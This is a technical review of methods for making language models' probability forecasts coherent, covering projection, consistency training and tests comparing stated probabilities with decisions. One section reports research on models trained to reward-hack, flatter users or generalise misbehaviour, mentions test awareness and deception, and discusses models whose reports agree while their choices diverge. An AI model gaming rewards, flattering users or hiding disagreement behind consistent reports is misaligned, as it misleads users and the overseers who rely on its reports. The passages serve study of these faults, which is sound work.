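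A theorem in the paper states when coherent components guarantee a coherent whole. It assumes that each number in the final set comes from exactly one component. The guarantee holds if and only if the constraints between components rule out nothing that the components' own constraints allow. If one model forecasts both sides of an election and another forecasts rain and no rain, any coherent pair from the first is consistent with any coherent pair from the second. If a constraint links the two models' questions, some combination of answers satisfies each model's own constraints but violates the shared one. The theorem shows that such answers exist, but not how often models give them.

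One alternative is to have every model answer every question coherently and then average the results. The average of coherent sets of answers is also coherent, but with four models this takes four times as many answers.

### Violations in 1,876 groups

To see how often mixing models causes violations, Kotawala used 402 groups of linked questions from Paleka and colleagues' collection and 67 from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged each model's eight answers to a question, then projected the averages so that each model was coherent across the whole group. For each question, Kotawala then used the answer from one model chosen at random. Four random assignments for each of the 469 groups gave 1,876 cases, so the cases are not independent sets of questions.

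In the table, a partition is a set of outcomes of which exactly one occurs. The Brier scores cover the cases with known outcomes.

| Constraint | Cases with a violation | Brier score before joint projection | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 66% | 0.2301 | 0.2165 |
| "A and B" | 33% | 0.2186 | 0.2110 |
| "A or B" | 43% | 0.2557 | 0.2584 |
| Partition | 94% | 0.1864 | 0.1817 |

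The 66% for negation is close to the maximum, because both questions go to the same model a quarter of the time and no violation can occur in those cases.

Unlike most violations in earlier sections, these come from disagreement between models, not from one model contradicting itself. Averaging 16 or 32 answers instead of eight hardly changed them, so random variation is not the main cause. Kotawala also replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, and 22% to 60% of the average violation remained, depending on the constraint. Violations also remained at temperature zero, which he takes as evidence against sampling noise. But if each run's answers were made coherent before mixing, as in the main experiment, only differences between runs could cause a violation, so the four-run control measures that variation and cannot rule it out as a cause.

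The experiment simulates how a system might distribute questions. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which model should answer each question and wrote the accompanying instructions. This halved the average violation on 20 partitions, but none of them became coherent.

A stronger group of models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, still gave inconsistent answers on 98% of the partitions, but the violations were 39% smaller on average. The size of a violation is the distance that projection moves the answers, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

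### What the gains mean

The improvements in the table are statistically clear for three of the four constraints, but the guarantee already determines their direction. For negation, it also determines their size. The average squared distance was 0.0286 per pair, or 0.0143 per question, and the measured gain was 0.0137, so the gain could have been closely estimated from the forecasts alone, without the outcomes. Kotawala also reports an overall gain of 0.018, but this is about three times the average of the four changes in the table, so the separate figures are safer to use.

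For "A or B", projection made the average score slightly worse. Kotawala attributes this to recorded outcomes that break the assumed logic. The guarantee supports that explanation, because projection cannot worsen the score in any case where the outcomes obey that logic.

Suppose the forecasts are 10% for A, 10% for B and 60% for "A or B". Given the first two, the third can be at most 20%, so projection moves all three to the nearest consistent values, 23.3%, 23.3% and 46.7%. If neither A nor B happens and all three questions resolve "no", the total squared error falls from 0.38 to 0.33. But if the records list A and B as "no" and "A or B" as "yes", perhaps because the third question used slightly different criteria, the error rises from 0.18 to 0.39. Anyone who imposes a constraint therefore has to check that the questions, as worded and resolved, obey it.

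A better Brier score also has limited practical value if the user would have corrected the numbers anyway. Kotawala simulated bets based on the forecasts. Under one rule for dividing the money, projection increased the average log return by 0.168, or about 18% more money per bet. Under two rules that already corrected most of the incoherence, the gain was 0.006, with a confidence interval that included zero.

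### Calibration before and after projection

The same study split the Brier score into its parts separately for each model. It also tested Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to known outcomes and uses it to correct new forecasts.

| Method | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight answers | 0.0357 | 0.0173 | 0.2280 |
| Projection | 0.0229 | 0.0201 | 0.2124 |
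| Platt scaling | 0.0004 | 0.0250 | 0.1850 |
| Platt scaling, then projection | 0.0005 | 0.0279 | 0.1822 |

Projection alone cut the calibration error by 36% and also improved the Brier score. After Platt scaling had nearly eliminated the calibration error, projection still improved the Brier score, but only through better resolution. Platt scaling did far more for calibration because it uses outcomes. Projection doesn't need them, which is an advantage on questions about 2035, whose outcomes aren't known yet.

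### Asking models to repair the conflict

Kotawala also tried three ways to reduce the violations on partitions. Giving each model five search results raised the average violation from 0.260 to 0.283 on 30 partitions, and 20 of the 30 did not improve. Telling the models about the whole partition reduced the average to 0.066, but five of the 30 got worse. Asking another language model to combine the answers reduced the average from 0.214 to 0.028 on 100 partitions, although seven got worse. Projection removed the violations completely in about a millisecond.

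As Kotawala points out, the comparison favours projection, which receives the exact constraint while the models have to infer it. In a further test, he told the models the constraint and showed them each other's earlier answers. The average violation on 20 partitions fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but none of the partitions became coherent. One likely reason is that each model revised its answer without seeing the others' revisions. If two models see that they both answered 60% and each drops to 40%, the total falls from 120% to 80% rather than to 100%.

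Language models can reconcile the numbers themselves if they can ask more questions. A leading reasoning model that could consult the other models before submitting a final set of numbers left no violations in 200 cases. It made almost seven calls per outcome, while projection needs only one.

These results measure consistency, and the most consistent method need not be the most accurate. On the questions from Paleka and colleagues' collection, joint elicitation had a better Brier score (0.153) than projection (0.208) or the uncorrected answers (0.220). But in the census study, it usually made the estimates for individual block groups worse. Linked forecasting questions may contain useful information about each other, which a model can use only if it sees them together. Projection adjusts the answers afterwards, so it cannot add that information.

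### Which coherent set is nearest?

Hess and Levine compare squared distance with two other ways to define "nearest", both based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Binary KL is the extra penalty the original probabilities would be expected to receive under the logarithmic score if the corrected probabilities were true. The penalty under this score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Transposed KL swaps the roles of the original and corrected probabilities.

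The choice matters most when the answers are far from coherent. For the four models whose answers add up to 250%, the three definitions give these corrections (rounded):

| Original answer | Squared distance | Binary KL | Transposed KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.5% | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| 73% | 35.5% | 32.6% | 30.0% |
| 67% | 29.5% | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| 71% | 33.5% | 30.5% | 29.0% |

Squared distance subtracts 37.5 points from every answer, which leaves the first category close to zero. Binary KL lowers the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, so a nonzero probability never falls to zero. All three corrections are coherent, but their probabilities for the first category differ by up to a factor of nine.

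Predd and colleagues' theorem, as Hess and Levine apply it, guarantees that the binary KL correction improves the logarithmic score whatever the outcome, just as the squared-distance correction improves the Brier score. Transposed KL suits forecasts based on counts. If each expert reports how often an event occurred in a known number of trials, weighting each distance by its number of trials gives the coherent probabilities that make the reports most likely.

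The choice of distance also matters when two answers concern the same event. If a model gives a probability of 1% under one wording and 50% under another, binary KL averages the log-odds and gives 9%, while squared distance and transposed KL both give the ordinary average, 25.5%. Binary KL gives more weight to extreme answers, which helps only if near-certainty was justified.

Hess and Levine identify a further problem when the numbers come from several experts who are each coherent. Suppose one expert gives rain a 40% chance and another gives it 60%. Minimizing squared distance gives 50%. If the first expert also gives a 60% chance of no rain, that adds no information, but the chance of rain in the nearest coherent set falls to 46.7% because the first expert's view is counted twice.

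They propose measuring each expert's disagreement over all the events whose probabilities follow from that expert's statements, or over a smaller set of basic events from which the rest follow. Averaging over those events gives each expert equal weight, however many probabilities the expert states explicitly. Systems that combine several models could similarly give more weight to a model that answers more of the linked questions.

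### Building the correction into a forecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested whether reconciling inconsistent forecasts could make a forecaster better on new questions. Their ArbitrageForecaster starts with one question and generates others linked to it by a consistency check. It asks a base model to forecast them all, then moves the forecasts to the coherent prices at which a bettor's guaranteed profit is largest. It returns only the corrected forecast for the original question.

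For two wordings of a question, this correction averages the log-odds of the forecasts, as minimizing binary KL does, so 70% and 40% both become 55.5%. The corrected forecaster can still be inconsistent. For example, if the base model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the corrected forecaster combines the first two into about 55% for the original question and the last two into about 65% for the first paraphrase.

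Applying the procedure to its own output reduces this gap but is expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls per question, and each further level multiplies that number by 49. Even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, Paleka and colleagues estimated a cost per question of about 2 cents for one level and $2,500 for four. They therefore tried only Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, which tests the law of total probability.

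The table shows average violations on the news questions, measured as guaranteed profit in cents. Each corrected version used four levels, except the ExpEvidence version, which applied the check four times in a row with new linked questions.

| Check | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and Paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
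| Paraphrase | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ExpEvidence | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| And | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Cond | 6.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| All ten checks | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| **Brier score** | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on the others. Correcting for Negation cut Negation violations by almost 90% but more than doubled violations of Cond, which links the chance of A, the chance of B given A, and the chance of both. It also increased the average violation over all ten checks by half. GPT-4o-mini may have given too little probability to the negations of complicated questions. Correcting for Negation would then have pushed its forecasts for "A and B" too high, which would explain why they became less consistent on And and Cond.

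The ExpEvidence version did better than the paper's general conclusion suggests, because its average violation fell on all ten checks. However, the share of Negation sets that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so contradictions on that check became more frequent but smaller on average.

The effect on accuracy also depended on the check. The Brier score improved by 5% to 6% with Paraphrase or ExpEvidence and worsened by about 9% with Negation. Paleka and colleagues concluded that accuracy did not reliably improve. The gains may come more from the additional forecasts than from the constraint, since averaging several related forecasts can reduce error by itself.

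The guarantee behind reconciliation does not prevent such losses, because it applies to all the linked forecasts together and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of them. In the example that opened this section, the total error halved but the first answer got worse, so a forecaster that returned only that answer would have become less accurate. The worse score with Negation suggests that GPT-4o-mini's weaker forecasts for the negated questions similarly pulled its better forecasts for the original questions away from the truth.

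## Training models to give consistent numbers

Reconciliation leaves the model unchanged, so its answers to the next set of questions will contain new contradictions. Consistency training updates the model's weights using a reward or penalty based on whether its answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why several well-known faults persist, including contradictory factual answers and agreement with whatever the user seems to believe. Each answer can look acceptable by itself, and the fault shows only when someone compares answers to related questions.

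Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor of text can contradict itself. For example, two authors might each write half of the training text. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes casually 80% of the time. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. Both figures correctly predict the text, but a user who wants to know whether the claim is true gets an answer that depends on style. A bettor could buy a $1 ticket on the claim at 20 cents, sell one at 80 cents and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because the training loss doesn't compare the two answers.

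### Three ways to impose a constraint

Pres and colleagues combine an ordinary training loss with a function that scores a whole group of related answers. They describe three ways to do this:

- A hard constraint allows only those weights for which the model's answers satisfy the constraint.
- A soft penalty adds the size of the violation, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss.
- Posterior regularization finds the nearest distribution of answers that satisfies the constraint and trains the model towards it, which turns projection into a training target.

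For two outcomes of which exactly one will occur, with stated probabilities a and b, a soft penalty could look like this:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (a + b − 1)²

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts compared with everything else the model is learning. If the model answers 0.6 and 0.6, the squared violation is 0.04.

### Why the penalty needs an anchor

The penalty is zero for every pair of answers that adds up to 1, however good or bad the forecast is:

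| Answers | Squared violation | Brier score if the first outcome occurs | Brier score if the second occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Projection would pick 0.5 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair, which cannot have a worse Brier score than the original. Training doesn't guarantee this, because changing the model's weights affects its answers to all questions at once. An adjustment that removes the violation can also move the answers to 0.9 and 0.1, or make the model answer 0.5 to every question. Pres and colleagues call such outcomes degenerate fixed points. They recommend training for consistency together with an ordinary objective, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point.

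A proper scoring rule on resolved questions rules out most of these solutions. Under such a rule, of which the Brier score is one, forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. If the first outcome occurs in 70% of similar cases, the expected squared error of the answer a is:

0.7 × (1 − a)² + 0.3 × a² = (a − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is lowest at a = 0.7. The penalty then pulls b to 0.3, even if nobody scores the second question. The same solution minimizes both terms, because the true probabilities are coherent and have a penalty of zero.

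Scoring a model on one question can leave its answers to linked questions undetermined, depending on the constraint that links them. For example, if an event happens 60% of the time and a hidden condition holds half the time, the event's probability could be 90% with the condition and 30% without it, or the reverse, because both pairs average to 60%. Scoring only the event cannot distinguish the two, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss with its conditional probabilities swapped. To prevent this, some of the training cases must also reveal whether the condition held.

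### Choosing what to penalise

Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the profit that a capped set of bets against its probabilities would guarantee. This penalty can be computed without knowing outcomes, and it changes smoothly enough to train on. It would catch contradictions that a list of separate checks, such as one for negations and one for conjunctions, could miss. He suggests including several wordings of each question, so that the penalty also covers contradictions between wordings, and perhaps having a second model search for questions that expose violations. He says the penalty should supplement other training signals, since coherent probabilities can still be arbitrary. His paper contains no training experiment.

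The guaranteed profit gives little indication of which answer is wrong. In the earlier example with four bins, 13 of the 14 answers fitted a 25% chance for each bin, and only the 31% for B0 was wrong. The best bets against that model sell B0 and its complement in equal amounts. A penalty on the profit would therefore lower both answers at first, even though the 75% for the complement was right. Kato's measure, the smallest average correction, would change only the 31%.

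The signal can also be weak. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's next-day return, the profit averaged 0.002 and reached 0.01 on only 6 of 100 stock-days. Even a perfect forecaster's Brier scores on such questions are far larger, so the penalty would need a large weight in a combined loss to have much influence.

Dragonevskiy's objective uses a bettor who may combine only a few statements at a time, such as a claim and its negation. This keeps the calculation manageable when there are many statements, but misses contradictions that appear only in larger groups. In the full proposal, the bettor is a small neural network that trains alongside the language model. It learns to find profitable bets, while the language model learns to give numbers that don't allow them.

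Scientist AI, the proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Richardson and colleagues that inspired Potash's test, comes from LawZero, a research organisation Bengio founded. Its designers have a more ambitious aim, which is for the loss for its Predictor to have a single minimum, at the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow from a chosen starting distribution and all the training data). At most one of the zero-penalty rows in the table above could then be the best solution. But training a network of limited size might not reach that minimum, and the posterior can be wrong if the data or the starting distribution is misleading.

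### Training against a bettor

Few experiments have tested whether training a language model on numerical consistency makes its answers more accurate or better calibrated. Dragonevskiy's comes closest to the objective described above. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on simple facts with known answers, such as which of two mountains is higher. The penalty was the profit from two kinds of bet, one on a statement and its negation, and the other on the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

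Dragonevskiy first trained four copies with the penalty but no scoring rule on the probabilities. Contradictions between statements and their negations nearly disappeared, and those between formats fell by about half, but two of the four runs collapsed and scored no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons. He found both degenerate solutions that the theory predicts: answers of 0.5 to everything, and extreme answers that agreed with one another but bore little relation to the truth.

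He then added a Brier score on statements with known answers and trained ten copies. The table shows averages across runs.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
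| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

With the Brier score, training for consistency did not reduce accuracy on facts, and eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. One of the other two narrowly missed it. The Brier score may not fully explain these results, because the second experiment also saved the best version from each run, using a validation score that included accuracy. It also used a weaker penalty, but four further runs at the original strength stayed accurate too.

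Training on facts alone greatly improved accuracy but made the contradictions slightly worse, so a more accurate model is not automatically more consistent. Similarly, when Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for good forecasts, its violations of the negation rule grew on both metrics they used.

Another set of runs used the Brier score without the penalty. This reduced the profit on negations to 0.118, because scoring a statement and its negation against the truth already pushes the two towards a total of 1. It did not improve consistency across formats, where the profit was 0.137. The penalty therefore accounts for the whole improvement across formats. On negations, the Brier score alone produced more than half of the reduction, and the penalty removed nearly all of the remaining profit.

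The gains carried over to some constraints not used in training, including transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). The average profit from violations of this rule was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone, and 0.0015 with the penalty and the Brier score. Conjunctions did not benefit; in the first experiment, the profit from them was 0.070 before training and 0.069 with the penalty. In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, most of the improvement on negations remained when "not" was expressed with a phrase that had not appeared in training.

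A larger model was harder to train. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, although four later runs with adjusted weights did not. A low violation can also mean little for this model, because even before training its answers were often close to 0% or 100%, which makes them consistent on many checks whether or not they are right. Dragonevskiy measured accuracy but not calibration. If a model answers with near-certainty and is right 85% of the time, it is overconfident by about 15 points, however consistent its answers are.

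### Training a separate model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on real forecasts. They left GPT-5.1 unchanged and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote linked questions: the opposite question, the alternatives that complete a set of exclusive outcomes, and a chain of increasingly general events. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately. The smaller model then received all the forecasts in the group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning and evidence, and gave a new probability for each question.

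Its training loss gave about equal weight to three terms:

- the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known
- the violations of the constraints, over all questions
- the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, over all questions

The last term acts as a second anchor, which matters for the generated questions because most of them have no recorded outcome. Its effect is easy to work out for a pair of exclusive outcomes that both start at 0.6, if neither has a known result. With equal weights, the loss for answers of x and x is:

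(2x − 1)² + (x − 0.6)²

The minimum is at x = 0.52. The total falls from 1.20 to 1.04, so the pair becomes much more consistent but not fully coherent. An answer of 0.9 and 0.1 would incur a large penalty.

On questions published after the training period, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The typical residual fell from about 22 to 7 percentage points for an event and its negation, and from about 47 to 15 points for larger sets of exclusive outcomes. The table compares these results with other ways to revise the same forecasts.

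| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations for negations and exclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |

The two methods that removed every violation were not the most accurate. Much of the trained model's advantage seems to come from evidence rather than the constraints. When Yuan and colleagues removed GPT-5.1's reasoning from the prompt, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%, about the same as with projection. GPT-5.1 had searched and reasoned afresh for each linked question, and the trained model could use what those searches found, while projection uses only the numbers.

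Platt scaling greatly improved calibration in Kotawala's study, but here it made both accuracy and consistency worse. A correction learned on one forecaster and set of questions may not help on another.

This is strong evidence that training can improve consistency and accuracy together, but the trained model is given all the linked questions at once. GPT-5.1 still contradicts itself when asked the questions separately. The main tests cover the same three kinds of constraint as the training, so they do not show whether the trained model would satisfy others, such as the law of total probability. The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, so a better score does not show how much of the gain comes from better calibration.

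### Training a model to agree with its later answers

One experiment did measure calibration directly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers still in view. A model's own answers are not new evidence, so its probabilities should not drift in any predictable direction. If a model gives option A 60%, a form of the law of total probability requires its probabilities for A after each possible first answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, to average 60% too. If it would give A 80% after answering A and 50% after answering anything else, the average is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, a drift of 8 points.

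Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained it and another open model to give the settled probabilities from the start, using questions from CommonsenseQA, a collection that tests everyday knowledge. Drift fell substantially on that collection and on two others. The table gives the Llama model's calibration error. "Seed answers" are the model's answers to the same question in separate conversations, which the researchers put into the prompt to reduce drift.

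| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked once, original model | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| One seed answer, before training | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| One seed answer, after training | 0.114 | 0.194 | 0.123 |
| Five seed answers, before training | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Five seed answers, after training | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Training improved calibration in four of the six comparisons and worsened it in two. The Brier score improved in five of the six, and accuracy barely changed. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers took the untrained model's probabilities from long runs of answers and the trained model's from the next answer alone. TinyMMLU also has only 100 questions, so its figures are noisy. Kim and colleagues, whose loss does not use the correct answers, conclude that reducing drift does not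 steadily improve calibration.

Andrews lists a few related results. Betz and Richardson made small models more coherent by training them on their own outputs, using synthetic data. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule, and the models also improved on new tasks. Because the second approach gives models correct answers to copy, it avoids degenerate solutions in a way that a consistency penalty cannot.

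### Training for calibration directly

If calibration is the goal, it may be simpler to reward it. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this for a model's confidence in its answers. The model chooses a confidence level from a fixed list, and the loss adds up the squared error of each level, weighted by the model's probability of choosing it. If the model is equally likely to choose 60% or 80% and its answer is right, the loss is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.10. *AlphaBet* (2026) similarly uses the Brier score as the main reward for agents that search for information and forecast events.

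Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with rewards of this kind matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. They warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened, since a sound 30% forecast looks bad whenever the event occurs. They also call for comparing this training with a simple correction applied to the model's answers afterwards, using the same data and computing budget. Consistency training needs the same comparison. Outcome-based rewards score each question separately, so they remove contradictions only to the extent that they bring every answer close to the truth. They also require known outcomes, which a consistency penalty does not.

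*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean that when a prompt asks for a random draw from some distribution, the model's outputs follow that distribution. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, a calibrated model would choose each number about 10% of the time. Calibration in this sense does not imply that events the model rates at 70% happen 70% of the time.

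Researchers trained 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 families of distributions, using either the exact target probabilities or many sampled answers. On 12 families left out of training, both methods typically cut the error to between a half and a quarter of its original size. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, though some became worse at arithmetic. These results are encouraging for consistency training because they show that fine-tuning can change a model's output probabilities in ways that carry over to new tasks. But every training prompt had a known correct distribution, which isn't available for a question about next year's election.

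### When consistency strengthens a fault

Training a model to agree with itself can spread its mistakes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on open models that they had first trained to misbehave. Some models exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking), some had learned from narrow bad advice to behave badly in general (emergent misalignment), some relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and some agreed with users' wrong answers (sycophancy). Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency training methods. Five created new training examples from the model's own outputs, for instance by choosing its most confident answer. The other two trained the model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it did to the same prompt without the cue.

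Across all seven methods, reward hacking decreased in 63% of the runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% and usually increased. The two methods based on paired prompts had larger effects, both good and bad, than the other five. One of them cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. The methods had no consistent effect on the models that relied on misleading patterns.

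Africa and Mani suggest that the training strengthens faults a model shows consistently and weakens those it shows erratically. The sycophantic models praised and agreed in much the same way whatever the prompt, while reward hacking took many different forms. The researchers also trained models on a single output per prompt, without selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking about as well but did not increase sycophancy. For the first five methods, the drop in reward hacking therefore seems to come mostly from training on the model's own outputs, and part of the rise in sycophancy from selecting or revising them.

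None of these experiments used numbers bound by an equation. The closest numerical equivalent is the rule that rewording a question should not change the answer. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 80% in two wordings and 50% in a third, and the correct probability is 50%. Training the answers to agree at their average of 70% improves the first two but makes the third wrong. Training them to match the majority makes all three 80%. If all three answers shared the same error, the training would not penalize it.

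Equations can expose some errors that rewording cannot. If a model gives 50% to each of three exclusive outcomes in every wording, its answers are stable, but they add up to 150%. The penalty then forces the probabilities to change, though not necessarily towards the truth. The risk that Africa and Mani found applies most directly to checks that only compare a model's answers across wordings. It also applies to equations when a model's errors satisfy them, but Africa and Mani's results do not show how often this happens.

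The increase in sycophancy also depended on the starting model. In the Llama models Africa and Mani compared, sycophancy rose by 20 percentage points when the model had not previously been trained on human preferences, and hardly changed when it had. They also use the starting model to explain why earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with one of these methods. Those researchers began with ordinary models, whose answers to unbiased prompts were mostly sound, so the models had good answers to copy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports further successes against sycophancy and against prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Its method enforces agreement between parts of the model's internal activity as well as its outputs.

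Pres and colleagues cite the warning but still favour consistency training. They want to remove particular contradictions that cause harm, not to make models perfectly consistent. They also argue that it is often easier to say how two answers should relate than to supply the right answer to each. This is true of most constraints on numbers. For example, anyone can check that the probabilities of three exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, while the correct probabilities may be unknown for years. They think a model that behaves consistently and describes its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit, and that deception would be harder to keep up across many related questions.

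They concede that a model could become consistent by adopting a coherent but unsafe policy. They also concede that strong pressure for consistency might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested. They therefore want to combine such training with tests for deception and for awareness of being tested. Africa and Mani give compatible advice, recommending that developers correct stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and test the model again afterwards. For numbers, the equivalent is to keep some resolved questions out of the training and check the model's accuracy and calibration on them.

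## Telling a changed estimate from a hidden disagreement

A consistency penalty depends only on the numbers a model states. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the model's estimates, but it can also teach the model to state consistent numbers while its decisions and advice still follow the old, conflicting ones. This might be worse than no training, because it hides the disagreement.

Suppose that a model gives an event and its negation a 60% chance each, when the true chances are 40% and 60%. In other conversations, it decides whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, or one that pays $1 if it does not. Before training, it buys either ticket at any price up to 60 cents. Consistency training could have three outcomes:

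| | Stated chances (event, negation) | Highest price paid (event, negation) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60%, 60% | 60 cents, 60 cents |
| The estimates improve | 40%, 60% | 40 cents, 60 cents |
| They agree on a wrong value | 90%, 10% | 90 cents, 10 cents |
| Only the reports agree | 40%, 60% | 60 cents, 60 cents |

In the last row, the stated chances are coherent and exactly right, so scoring them against outcomes would reveal no fault. But a bettor could sell the model both tickets for 55 cents each, collect $1.10 and pay out only $1.

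### Whether the distinction needs beliefs

The table compares stated numbers with choices, both of which anyone can observe, to see whether the numbers predict the choices. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the model in the last row "really believes" 60% and 60%.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a similar approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They start from the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They measure only how well such predictions work and leave open whether this is the right account of belief.

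Some assumption about preferences is still necessary. The model might buy both tickets at 55 cents because it values owning tickets. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, points out that any behaviour fits some sufficiently strange combination of beliefs and preferences. A test therefore needs a standard for how a rational agent's statements and choices should relate.

### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

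In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive such a standard from weak assumptions. They do not specify what the model values, and they allow its choices to be partly random, but they assume that the value of a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient has the disease. Without that assumption, the model could prefer to diagnose certain patients, and any set of decisions would be compatible with any stated probabilities.

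Two conditions follow. One is that the stated probability must include everything that the model's decisions reveal about the patient's condition. Imagine 100 patients, each of whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease:

| Decision, in a separate conversation | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose heart disease | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Rule it out | 60 | 10 (17%) |

The stated probability of 30% is calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients have the disease. But the decisions partly separate the sick from the healthy, which someone who knew only that each patient had a 30% chance could not do. The decisions must reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

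The other condition is that, as the stated probability of disease rises, choices must shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. The models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, so Yamin and colleagues use a linear program to search for relative values of these three actions that would make the choices fit. They prove that the data could have come from a nearly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities if and only if both conditions hold.

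The tests covered four diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases each. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built for fever and crying. Each language model gave its probability in one conversation and its decision in another.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from knowing the decision (95% interval) | Tasks where choices clearly followed the stated probability |
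|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) | 2 of 4 |

The middle column shows how much the decision helps to predict the patient's true condition when the stated probability is already known, and it should be zero. A statistical test rejected the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the decision clearly improved the predictions in only eight. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not solve the problem. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the second condition.

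A model can fail the first condition without having a second, hidden estimate. Suppose a model typically estimates 20% for one patient and 40% for another, but happens to give 30% for both. In separate conversations, it will diagnose the second patient more often. Its decisions then contain information missing from the stated probabilities, but only because those probabilities were noisy.

Smolin and Wilder's method treats every answer as a noisy reading of one underlying number. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each case, three asking for a probability and 13 for a decision. The cases concerned kidney disease screening, the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent. Smolin and Wilder inferred the underlying number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

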